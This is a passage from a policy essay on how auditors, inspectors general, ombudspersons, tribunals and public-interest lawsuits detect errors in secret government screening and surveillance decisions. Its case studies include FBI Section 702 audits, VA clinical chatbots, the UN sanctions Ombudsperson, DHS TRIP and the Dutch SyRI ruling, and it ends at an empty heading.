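A fault that affects one traveller in 10,000 would wrongly flag 100 people in a million, and an auditor who read 100 files would almost certainly miss it. An auditor who reads 100 files has a 63% chance of catching a 1-in-100 fault, but only if they recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it in only half of the files that have it, the chance drops to 39%. If the fault leaves no trace in the files, the chance is zero however many the auditor reads.

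Errors are much easier to find when reviewers know where to look. In the earlier example of 10,000 harmless applicants, the system wrongly flagged 60 of the 200 who had reissued phone numbers. Ten files picked at random from all 10,000 would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of those 60, while ten picked from the 200 would have about a 97% chance. But someone has to suspect first that reissued numbers cause errors, and a complaint from one affected person would be an easy way to learn this.

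Errors also cluster. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarised reviews of searches in 17 FBI divisions, in which 0.9% of 19,364 searches failed the legal test. One division conducted only 2% of the searches but accounted for over a quarter of the failures, with a failure rate of 11.6%. An auditor who visited only the other 16 would have missed that division's problems and underestimated the overall failure rate.

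### The Carter Page applications

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's four applications to watch Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI's accuracy checks, called the Woods Procedures, require agents to keep a supporting document for each factual statement in an application. The inspector general found "fundamental and serious errors" in how the FBI had followed them, according to Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI’s surveillance applications*.

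The FBI cited Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion, but its applications omitted that he had told the CIA about some of those contacts and that the CIA had approved him as an "operational contact" for several years. An FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as not being a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty. The omission is close to a pure context error, because the contacts were real and the judge never heard a fact that made them look more innocent. Page could have supplied that fact himself had he known about the applications. The inspector general's staff could find it because, unlike the engineer's leaking roof, it was in government records.

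The inspector general had picked the four applications because they were controversial, so they could not show whether the Page case was unusual. His office therefore began an audit of 29 other applications, reported errors in March 2020, and published a final report in September 2021 recommending ways to make applications more accurate. A random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one application with a fault that affects one in ten, but only a 25% chance if the fault affects one in a hundred. Checking each statement against its supporting document can reveal unsupported claims but not omissions, such as the FBI's failure to include Page's CIA history.

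The scandal led to more auditing. In 2020 the Attorney General told the FBI to set up an internal audit office, which later checked samples of searches as well as applications. It found that 82% of 2,159 searches from 2020–21 met the legal test, as did 96% of 558 searches from 2021–22.

### The participants filter

The FBI stores its share of the Section 702 data in a system that analysts search by name, phone number or email address. From 2014 the system included a tool called the participants filter. Suppose an analyst was reading the messages of a suspected hacker in Minsk. The filter listed everyone who had exchanged messages with him, and the analyst could pick one, say a dentist in Ohio, and read only the dentist's messages. By 2024, searching for the dentist's name would have required a written reason, approval and a record, but the analyst could pick the dentist from the list without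 any of these.

The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews the FBI's searches but has no access to the system. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits to field offices, and during a review at one office in August 2024 they began to question the filter. They alerted the surveillance court and spent about six months working out what the filter did. In February 2025 they concluded that picking a participant ran a new search of the raw data rather than sorting the results of the old one. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it to prompt users for reasons and log each use, and switched it back on later that year.

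By then analysts had been using the filter for more than ten years, and the system had not recorded those uses. The lawyers thought that most of the unrecorded searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal test if the original search did. They also thought that any searches for Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. Some of those rules were newer than the filter, so the earliest searches did not break all of them.

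Even a review of every logged search would have missed the problem, because the hidden searches were not in the log. The lawyers noticed it because they had seen the system in use. An auditor of an AI vetting system would similarly need to watch officials use it and check whether the audit log records everything they do.

People disagree about how much harm the filter did. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by a federal watchdog's staff, considers the privacy risk "likely to have been minimal". The filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already returned, so an analyst could have found the dentist's messages by scrolling. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal policy institute that wants to require warrants for searches about Americans,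 calls the violations systemic. It points out that nobody counted, approved or audited these searches, so nobody can know what abuses occurred.

The staff have a good argument about the messages themselves, but the rules also exist to stop an analyst from singling out an American without a reason, and the filter made singling someone out easier. An analyst with a grudge against the dentist could have used it. There is no evidence that anyone did, but such use would have left no record.

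The Brennan Center, citing press reports, adds that the FBI kept using another, similar filter and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on these tools is still secret. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the legal deadline for releasing it had passed almost two weeks earlier. The government was still withholding it at the end of October, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC, a privacy organisation, has sued to obtain the ruling.

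### What the 98.5% compliance rate counts

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff also report that 98.5% of the FBI's searches about Americans followed the rules between April and November 2024. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress had ordered, puts the figure at 98.6% for the full year to April 2025. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives 98.9%.

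The three overseers' figures all come from the same reviewers, the lawyers of the National Security Division, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people and read many documents but did not check individual searches. The National Security Division also represents the intelligence agencies before the surveillance court. It has a long record of reporting the FBI's violations, including the filter, so there is no particular reason to think it is covering for the FBI. Still, if its lawyers consistently overlook some kind of error, that error will be missing from all three figures.

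The inspector general's breakdown is more informative than the headline rate. Of 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as being about Americans, 127 broke the rules:

| Problem | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Failure to narrow the search as agreed | 13 |
| Not enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| No approval from the FBI's deputy director for searches about the media | 7 |
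| Inadequate written reasons | 3 |

A search for a mistyped phone number can bring up a stranger's messages, though the inspector general presents typing errors as administrative mistakes, which they are for the analyst. Most of the 18 unjustified searches are even closer to the engineer's problem, because the FBI lacked the facts to connect the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. So these lawyers do check whether the file shows who was using a phone number. They would reject a file with no evidence of this, but might still accept one with outdated evidence.

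The rate leaves out any search the FBI did not label as being about an American. In samples totalling 11,165 searches labelled as being about foreigners, the lawyers found 66 that were really about Americans, or 0.6%. One analyst working from outdated guidance had run 37 of the 66.

The published compliance rate also leaves out every use of the old participants filter. Each use to pick out Americans would have lacked a written reason and approval, so counting 1,000 such uses that year would cut the rate from 98.6% to about 89%, and counting 9,000 would cut it to just under 50%. Both counts are invented, and a search without approval may still have had a good reason. But nobody can rule either count out, so the Brennan Center is right that the rate cannot be taken at face value. The rate does support the narrower conclusion that compliance in logged searches has improved a great deal since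 2019–21, when single batches of searches produced tens of thousands of violations.

Stricter checking may also have discouraged legitimate searches. The FBI ran about 57,000 searches about Americans in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 in the following year. Several officials told the inspector general they feared that analysts were avoiding searches they ought to run. Some analysts reportedly spoke of "FISA jail" for colleagues who made mistakes, though none of those interviewed admitted to holding back themselves. An auditor who checks only the searches that were run will not see those that analysts avoided, including any that might have cleared somebody.

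The engineer would learn little from any of this, because the strictest rules protect Americans. The oversight board's staff did review the vetting of foreign travellers, but their main criticism was that it might fall short of the national security aims Congress had set. The NSA told them that extending the vetting to drug trafficking had been "monumental" for identifying applicants' possible connections to the trade. But the engineer also had a possible connection, and an out-of-date phone database would produce more of them, so the number found is little evidence of how well the vetting works.

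### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, lets its staff use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a review in October 2025 and three months later issued an early warning about a potential risk to patients in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Veterans are better placed than people on a watchlist because they can read their medical records, but they may not know that a chatbot drafted them.

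Staff had set up an app for sharing prompts, the written instructions that users give a chatbot. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. The VA applied the federal safeguards for high-impact AI to an existing AI tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not to the chatbots, which staff were using for similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text that may end up in someone's medical record.

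The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for mentions of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff may not have known that a chatbot had contributed to a mistake. The inspectors could not draw a sample of records that AI had helped write, because the VA had no way of identifying them. They cited an outside study in which 1.5% of a chatbot's clinical output was made up, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The VA's rate could be higher or lower because its prompts and tools were different.

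The review therefore found missing safeguards rather than errors in patients' notes. The inspectors read policies, messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders at the VA's health and technology offices. They used Copilot Chat to help review the evidence and checked its output against the originals. A veteran reading her own notes would immediately spot a drug she had never taken, while an inspector would have to compare the notes with her prescriptions or ask her.

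The early warning had some effect. The VA gave patient safety staff a seat on a committee that assesses AI and planned to add an AI category to its safety reports. It accepted two of the inspector general's three recommendations outright and agreed in principle to the third, which was to define which clinical uses are allowed. Staff were already using the chatbots when the review began, and the target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year and a half later.

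### Who can dismiss the auditor

The president can dismiss most inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those at the VA and the health department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

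On this reasoning, the law can delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but it does little to protect an inspector general whom the president is determined to remove. The VA chatbot review shows that career staff can still publish criticism after their chief has been dismissed. We cannot tell whether the dismissals have made inspectors general more cautious about what they investigate, because there are no reports from audits that were never started.

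Agencies can still ignore inspectors general who keep their jobs. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches about politicians and journalists, and the former deputy director said he had turned down several. The Justice Department's inspector general's office could not examine those refusals because the FBI keeps records only of the requests it approves. The office recommended recording all requests. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without adding any privacy protection for Americans, and the office responded that a spreadsheet would be enough. The next deputy director declined to be interviewed, and the office decided not to try to compel him, mainly because he had been in the job for only about a month of the period under review.

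The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a separate agency with up to five members, chosen from both parties, and it needs at least three to make official decisions. In January 2025 the White House dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the three sued and won in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in July. The board had approved work on its latest study of Section 702 in December 2024, while it still had enough members. When the study came out in April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to decide whether to renew the law, Williams was the only member listed. The staff published it under a policy for periods without a quorum, and the board never voted on its findings.

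In 2023 the board split three to two over whether a court should approve searches about Americans, with Williams in the minority and the three members later dismissed in the majority. The 2026 staff report may well be accurate, and it states that the board did not vote on it. But a full board would probably have argued about whether the filter's privacy risk was minimal, and Congress could have read both sides.

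The president has less control over the Government Accountability Office (GAO) because it works for Congress, but it too depends on the records an agency keeps. GAO (2026) examined FBI assessments, a preliminary type of investigation that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments, and it acknowledged that this probably leads to an undercount. The Justice Department also audits a sample of national security assessments in each field office, but only about once every four years.

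## Ombudspersons and tribunals that investigate secret decisions

An auditor decides which files to read, so the engineer in Nairobi could wait years before one read hers. Some bodies instead accept a complaint from a person who only suspects that a secret decision was made. They examine the file and reply, but the reply may not confirm that there was any decision. The complainant has a motive to object and perhaps contrary information, both of which auditors tend to lack. The four bodies in the table mostly review officials' decisions or the results of simple name matching, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

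| Body | Who may complain | What it sees | Power to order a remedy | What the complainant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | People and organisations on the UN's ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida sanctions list | What governments choose to share, and what the petitioner says | None, but a recommendation to remove a name is hard to override | The outcome and an edited copy of the report |
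| UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Anyone who believes a public body has unlawfully used covert powers against them | Whatever it requires the agencies to hand over | Yes, including compensation and destruction of records | A summary if they win, otherwise only that they did not |
| US Data Protection Review Court | People whose data reached the US from the EU, the UK or a few other European countries | The record of an intelligence official's investigation, and more if it asks | Yes, such as deletion of data | The same statement whatever the outcome |
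| US Traveler Redress Inquiry Program | Travellers who had trouble at an airport or border | The watchlist record and the intelligence behind it | The centre that runs the watchlist can change it | Usually nothing about whether they were on the list |

### How Kadi's lawsuits led to the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so without showing him any evidence. He sued, and in *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2008) the European Court of Justice held that it could review EU measures that implement UN sanctions. It found that the EU had violated his right to defend himself, and gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze, so he sued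 again.

European governments now risked having to disobey either the UN Security Council or their own courts. In December 2009, partly in response to such lawsuits, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review petitions from people on the list. Kadi petitioned, and the UN removed him from the list in October 2012. He won a final ruling in his second lawsuit in 2013, when the Court of Justice found that the EU had no evidence to support the allegations against him.

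The Ombudsperson can only recommend a removal to the sanctions committee, which consists of the Security Council's 15 members. But since 2011 such a recommendation has taken effect after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. As of May 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

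The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) reports that the office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33. *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, a UN press release copied by Bahamas Customs, records another removal that June. The 69% does not measure how often listings are wrong, because, as with insurance appeals, people choose whether to petition. The Ombudsperson also asks whether the listing has a reasonable basis now, so someone who belonged to al-Qaeda and has since left can succeed.

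### Why it helps to meet the petitioner

The Ombudsperson first spends four to six months asking governments for information and, where possible, the evidence behind it. Governments do not have to reply. In the two cases completed between late March and September 2024, seven states did not respond, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). Some states that had proposed a listing sent detailed information, while others sent only their opinion on whether the name should stay on the list.

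The next stage, which the office calls dialogue, lasts up to four months. In two recent cases the Ombudsperson travelled to the petitioner's country and met the authorities before the interview. This order lets the Ombudsperson ask the petitioner about what the authorities said. If the engineer were on the UN list, officials in Nairobi could tell the Ombudsperson about her messages, and the Ombudsperson could then ask her why she was writing to that man. She could explain that he was her landlord and her roof was leaking, and the Ombudsperson could check this with a neighbour. A British special advocate who learned of the messages from the secret file normally could not ask her about them.

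An interview can therefore reveal a context error even if every fact in the file is correct. It can also reveal a record error, because the engineer would probably say that she had never written to the man and had only just got the phone number. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson considers in-person meetings essential for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. We cannot tell how many of the 72 successful petitions depended on an interview, because the full reports are confidential.

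The Ombudsperson must also respect any limits a government sets on disclosing its information, so the engineer might get only vague questions about people she knew and never think to mention her landlord. A risk score alone would help her even less, as it would in a gist.

Petitioners learn more than they would from the other three bodies. The Ombudsperson sent edited copies of his report to Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman whom the committee removed in February 2025, and to a petitioner it had refused the previous October. Dumont's case took nearly 14 months, and the committee removed him exactly 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented the report. In the same period, it refused two petitions, each on the day he presented his report.

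The procedure is expensive and depends on the UN's budget. In one case the office had no money for travel, so the Ombudsperson cancelled interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and held them only after a two-month extension. In another, security reasons prevented him from meeting the petitioner, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, works on a consultant's contract. He gave notice in March 2025 that he would leave that October.

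In August 2026 the Security Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year, mainly because of a dispute over Iran sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The deadlock need not stop petitions, since the committee decided two in early 2025 before it had a new chair.

Interviewing everyone who complained would be difficult in a large surveillance programme. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. If one in a thousand had complained, there would have been about 350 complaints that year, whereas the Ombudsperson accepted 112 petitions in roughly 15 years.

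### Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints, free of charge, about covert surveillance by public bodies and the conduct of the intelligence agencies. The tribunal's president, Singh, calls it "in substance a court" in his speech *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, complainants don't need to prove that anyone watched them.

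The tribunal can avoid disclosing secret facts by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the complainant's allegations are true and hearing public arguments about whether such surveillance would be lawful. This is a good way to find rule errors. But *Powers and Safeguards*, a chapter of a 2015 review of British surveillance law, explains that the tribunal examines the facts of a case in private, without the complainant. The complainant can submit evidence at the start but won't know which parts of the file to address, so record and context errors are harder to catch.

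A complainant who loses at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal learns only that it has made no finding in their favour, which could mean either that nobody watched them or that somebody did so lawfully. One of the tribunal's predecessors, set up in 1985, gave an equally ambiguous answer, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*.

The tribunal tells successful complainants more. In 2015 it told Amnesty International that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had kept Amnesty's intercepted messages longer than the rules allowed. The tribunal had at first mistakenly said that the messages belonged to an Egyptian human rights group.

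In the years before the 2015 review, the tribunal dismissed around half of all complaints as frivolous or vexatious. Many of those complainants may have been wrong about being watched, but people under secret surveillance may also know too little to sound credible. The Register (2016) reported that the tribunal had never upheld a complaint about surveillance by the intelligence agencies until complainants could use the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. All the earlier surveillance may have been lawful, but the change suggests that the right to complain was much more useful to people who knew what the agencies were doing.

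The tribunal can require the agencies to produce documents, but it still relies on their honesty. MI5 gave its false account to this tribunal in the case brought by "Beth".

### The Data Protection Review Court and the Latombe case

The United States created the Data Protection Review Court in 2022, after the EU's top court struck down two agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to America. The review court is part of the Justice Department and is not an ordinary federal court.

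Suppose a teacher in Lyon suspects that American intelligence agencies have her emails. She can complain to the French data protection regulator without showing that the agencies have her data. The regulator forwards the complaint to the civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who investigates and can order a remedy. If the teacher asks for a review, a panel of three judges examines the case, and a special advocate argues for her interests. The advocate is not her lawyer, but can send her written questions after officials have checked them for secrets.

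The panel's decision binds the intelligence agencies, but the teacher gets a standard statement that the review either found no violations or resulted in an order to fix them. The Commerce Department must check at least every five years whether the agencies have declassified anything about her case, and tell her if they have. The engineer could not use this procedure because it does not cover Kenya.

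Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the EU decision that allows the data transfers. On 3 September 2025, in *Latombe v Commission*, the EU's General Court rejected his case. According to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*, it accepted that the Data Protection Review Court was an independent tribunal, citing the strict conditions for appointing its judges. The General Court also held that "bulk collection", which gathers large amounts of data without specific targets, does not need approval in advance as long as judges can review it afterwards.

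Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the judges do not make them independent.
2. An EU court should consider what kind of legal text created the tribunal, and this one was not "previously established by law".
3. Bulk collection needs approval in advance from a judge or an administrative authority.
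4. The president can secretly change the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

The second ground has practical importance because a president can change an executive order without Congress, including one that limits the president's own intelligence agencies. *EU-US Data Transfers*, by the European privacy group noyb, calls Latombe's challenge narrow and argues that a broader one, especially about President Trump's use of executive orders, should succeed. Lawfare similarly suggested that the judgment may reflect the weakness of Latombe's arguments more than the strength of the agreement. The General Court also assessed the EU's decision as of July 2023, before Trump dismissed three members of the oversight board meant to review this complaints procedure.

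The lawsuit is about whether the judges are independent and the safeguards are adequate. Even if Latombe loses the appeal, the ruling will not show that the judges find the errors complainants would have raised.

### Travellers and the watchlist

The Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) takes complaints from travellers who have had trouble. A man whom airport staff search before every flight can apply online. If his complaint seems related to the terrorist watchlist, staff send it to the FBI-run Threat Screening Center. The centre asks the agency that nominated him for the list whether its information is still valid, then decides whether to keep, change or remove his entry. If he only shares a name with someone on the list, he may receive a number to use when he books flights.

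US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*. Only 289 involved people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| No change to their watchlist status | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 |
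| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 |

So 268 of these people were on the list, and the review led to removal or a lower status for 97 of them (36%). Some of the original listings may have been correct, since the centre also removes people whose circumstances have changed. The figures exclude foreigners, who can also apply. In an older count that covers all applicants, many applications had stalled early. Of the 66,455 inquiries the programme received between February 2007 and August 2009, 15,183 were still waiting for paperwork (DHS 2010).

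Americans on the No Fly List have an additional procedure, which the government introduced after losing *Latif v. Holder* (2014). They can ask the government to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to give its reasons, and they can then send evidence in reply. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. By its end, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One person made a final appeal and stayed on the No Fly List.

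If someone who has used DHS TRIP also sues over the watchlist, the centre asks the relevant agencies to send any updates within ten days. This can get the person removed from the list without a court ruling. When GAO examined the programme, there was no such overall deadline for people who complained but did not sue. GAO made 24 recommendations, several of them about setting or monitoring time limits, and the agencies had carried out one of the 24 by August 2025.

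DHS TRIP would probably not help the engineer either. She has not had trouble at an airport or border, because she cannot get that far without a visa.

### Answers that neither confirm nor deny

Watchlist complainants usually cannot learn whether they are on the list. According to GAO, the government withholds this because a suspect who found out could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. Disclosure might also reveal how an agency had identified them. A terrorist group could have each member complain to find out which of them the government knew about.

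To keep the names on a watchlist secret, officials must give the same non-answer to travellers who are not on it. If they told every unlisted traveller that they were not on the list, anyone who received a vaguer reply could guess that they were. As a result, thousands of people with no watchlist entry cannot get confirmation of that.

The secrecy hides corrections as well as suspicions. In the GAO figures, 118 of the 289 reviews ended in a removal, a lower status or a finding of mistaken identity, but a person who receives a vague letter can't tell whether officials fixed the problem, misunderstood it or found nothing wrong. GAO also asked the programme to make better use of its customer surveys, but travellers who don't know whether their records changed can judge little beyond the speed and politeness of the staff.

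The government could disclose more without revealing much about the people who remain on the list. Suppose DHS TRIP had told the 88 people it removed, and the 21 it had mistaken for someone else, that it had corrected a watchlist problem, and had sent everyone else the usual letter. About 19,900 people would have received that letter, and only 180 of them were still on the list, so a recipient who knew nothing else about their case would have had less than a 1% chance of being listed. The letter would reveal more to someone searched on every flight, but that person would already have good reason to suspect a listing.

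A letter confirming a correction would still carry some risk, because it would tell a dangerous person removed by mistake that they could travel more freely. Explaining the correction would be riskier, because the explanation, like a gist, could alert someone under surveillance. Secrecy seems easier to justify for the reasons behind a listing than for the fact that officials have corrected one.

The case for withholding totals is even weaker. GAO published the outcomes of 289 reviews without identifying anyone. A body with only two or three complaints might have to combine several years of figures to prevent a complainant from working out their own result, but this would justify only a delay in publishing them, not permanent secrecy.

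### People who never complain

All four bodies depend on somebody suspecting a decision and knowing where to complain. This is a problem even for the UN sanctions list, which is public. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, and suggests that many people on the list don't know the procedure exists. A person whose emails an analyst reads by mistake may not know there is anything to complain about.

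We cannot calculate what share of wrongly listed Americans use DHS TRIP, because the government withholds the number of Americans on the watchlist. The 289 people had all noticed something wrong, such as extra screening or a refused application for faster border checks. That figure probably omits people whom the watchlist affects less visibly.

A partial remedy is to let an independent body open investigations on its own initiative. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner does this alongside the tribunal. The commissioner's office oversees the use of covert powers by more than 600 public authorities, including through inspections, according to a statement by the prime minister in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). The office's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025) includes a chapter on errors and an annex on the serious ones. Earlier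 reports described police searching innocent people's homes after someone linked an internet address to the wrong customer, a mistake similar to the one with the engineer's phone number.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner must tell a person about an error if it caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest, and must inform them of their right to go to the tribunal. This can help someone who never suspected anything, but only if an inspector finds the error or an agency reports it. National security may count against telling them.

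The US watchlisting system has internal reviews that don't require a complaint. The Threat Screening Center is supposed to review Americans' entries regularly, but GAO recommended that it start monitoring whether it does so on time. GAO also asked the National Counterterrorism Center, which handles nominations linked to international terrorism, to review its nominations of Americans every year. These reviews can catch outdated entries, but they rely on the agencies that created the list.

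A body that both hears complaints and starts its own investigations can use one person's complaint to help others. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has both powers. After people complained, Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt and the Dutch ombudsman examined the childcare benefits system. If the engineer told a body with both powers about her reissued phone number, its investigators could look for the same mistake in every file, including those of people who had never complained.

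This works less well for context errors, because the investigators would probably have to ask each person for an explanation, and asking might reveal the surveillance the agency wants to keep secret.

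## Organisations that sue without a named victim

A complaint body may never look for a reissued phone number if nobody complains about one. In some jurisdictions, an organisation can ask a court to strike down a whole system without identifying anyone the system has harmed. American standing rules usually prevent this, as they did in *Clapper*, but European law allows it in several ways. Organisations have used these routes against two automated systems for scoring people, one in the Netherlands and one in France. Both systems look for errors or fraud in welfare payments, so they are closer to AI vetting than most of the evidence so far, but neither involves national security.

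### Challenging secret surveillance in the abstract

The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people who can claim to be victims of a violation. It relaxes this rule for secret surveillance, because people who don't know they are being watched cannot prove it. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a Russian editor objected that mobile phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. He could not show that anyone had listened to his own calls.

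The court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because it targets a group they belong to or because it allows the interception of anyone who uses the service. It then asks whether the applicant's own country offers effective remedies. If it does not, the applicant can challenge the law without showing any personal risk. If it does, the applicant must show that something about their situation potentially puts them at risk, which is far easier than proving interception. Zakharov won his case, and he did not have to show a personal risk because the Russian law covered every mobile user and Russian courts helped only people who could already prove that someone had intercepted their calls.

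In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), sixteen organisations and individuals challenged the bulk interception that Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed. The court held that bulk interception can be lawful if it has safeguards from start to finish, but found that Britain lacked three of them. Nobody independent of the government approved the warrants, the applications for warrants did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms linked to a particular person. These were all errors in the rules, so the court did not need to examine whether an analyst had misread anybody's messages.

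Two years later, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom*, the court let people living abroad complain about interception carried out in Britain. So the engineer in Nairobi could probably challenge the law if a British agency had collected her messages in Britain, but she would not learn about the phone number by winning.

### Suing on behalf of other people

Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people. The organisation's articles of association must commit it to those interests, and it must promote them in practice. Since 2020 these organisations have also faced stricter rules on governance and funding, though courts can relax these rules for groups that sue on principle and do not seek damages.

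Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them. This is little use to someone who doesn't know about a decision. Member states may also let such a body act without anyone's authorisation, but it cannot then claim compensation for the people affected. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer federation suing in this way did not have to identify a particular person whose data the company had misused.

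Article 80 of the GDPR is least useful for the most secret decisions, because the GDPR does not apply to national security and a separate directive covers police data. That directive provides only for representation that the affected person has authorised.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked a minister to use SyRI for a project, which usually covered a neighbourhood. A processing agency combined their records, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for less likely ones, and flagged anyone whose score reached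 a cut-off. The agency then restored the names of the people flagged, and government analysts decided whom to report as worth investigating.

The government could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person it named. One example of a warning sign was having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. A man who restores old cars as a hobby could fit that description, and flagging him would be a context error.

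Three civil rights groups, an organisation representing psychotherapists and their patients, a council representing benefit claimants, and two authors sued over SyRI in March 2018. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* names the authors as Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. A trade union federation joined the seven claimants. The court rejected the authors' claims because they had given no facts connecting their own lives to SyRI's data, so the case would have ended there if they had sued alone. They could have asked whether a risk report named them, but the government did not have to tell people that it had merely processed their records.

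The State withheld the risk model, its warning signs and the data used in each project, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if it disclosed them. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court said it could not check this, or whether anyone had properly tested the model. It accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning, but noted that the law left room for it.

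The organisations won their claim that the rules for SyRI violated the right to private life. The court held that fighting fraud could justify some interference with that right, but that the rules were too opaque for anyone to verify that the interference was proportionate. It also objected that the rules allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data and that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

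The State lost partly because it had kept its evidence secret. Under the American state secrets privilege, such secrecy usually disadvantages the plaintiff instead. A Dutch court might have deferred more to the State if the State had argued that disclosure would endanger national security.

The organisations asked for much more than they won:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| An end to the rules for SyRI | The court declared them not binding |
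| A ruling that SyRI made automated decisions banned by the GDPR | Not decided |
| The risk models from two projects | Refused, partly because the organisations could use a separate administrative procedure |
| Destruction of all the personal data | Refused as too general and too dependent on individual circumstances |

The court did not find that any particular risk report was wrong or that SyRI was biased. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants. But without the model, the court could not assess whether the safeguards were sufficient.

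The Dutch government did not appeal the judgment, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*. *The SyRI Victory*, by Digital Freedom Fund, which funds such lawsuits, reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response and that many local councils questioned theirs. If those reviews led to corrections, the judgment helped people whose cases the court never considered, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

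### The French family-benefits score

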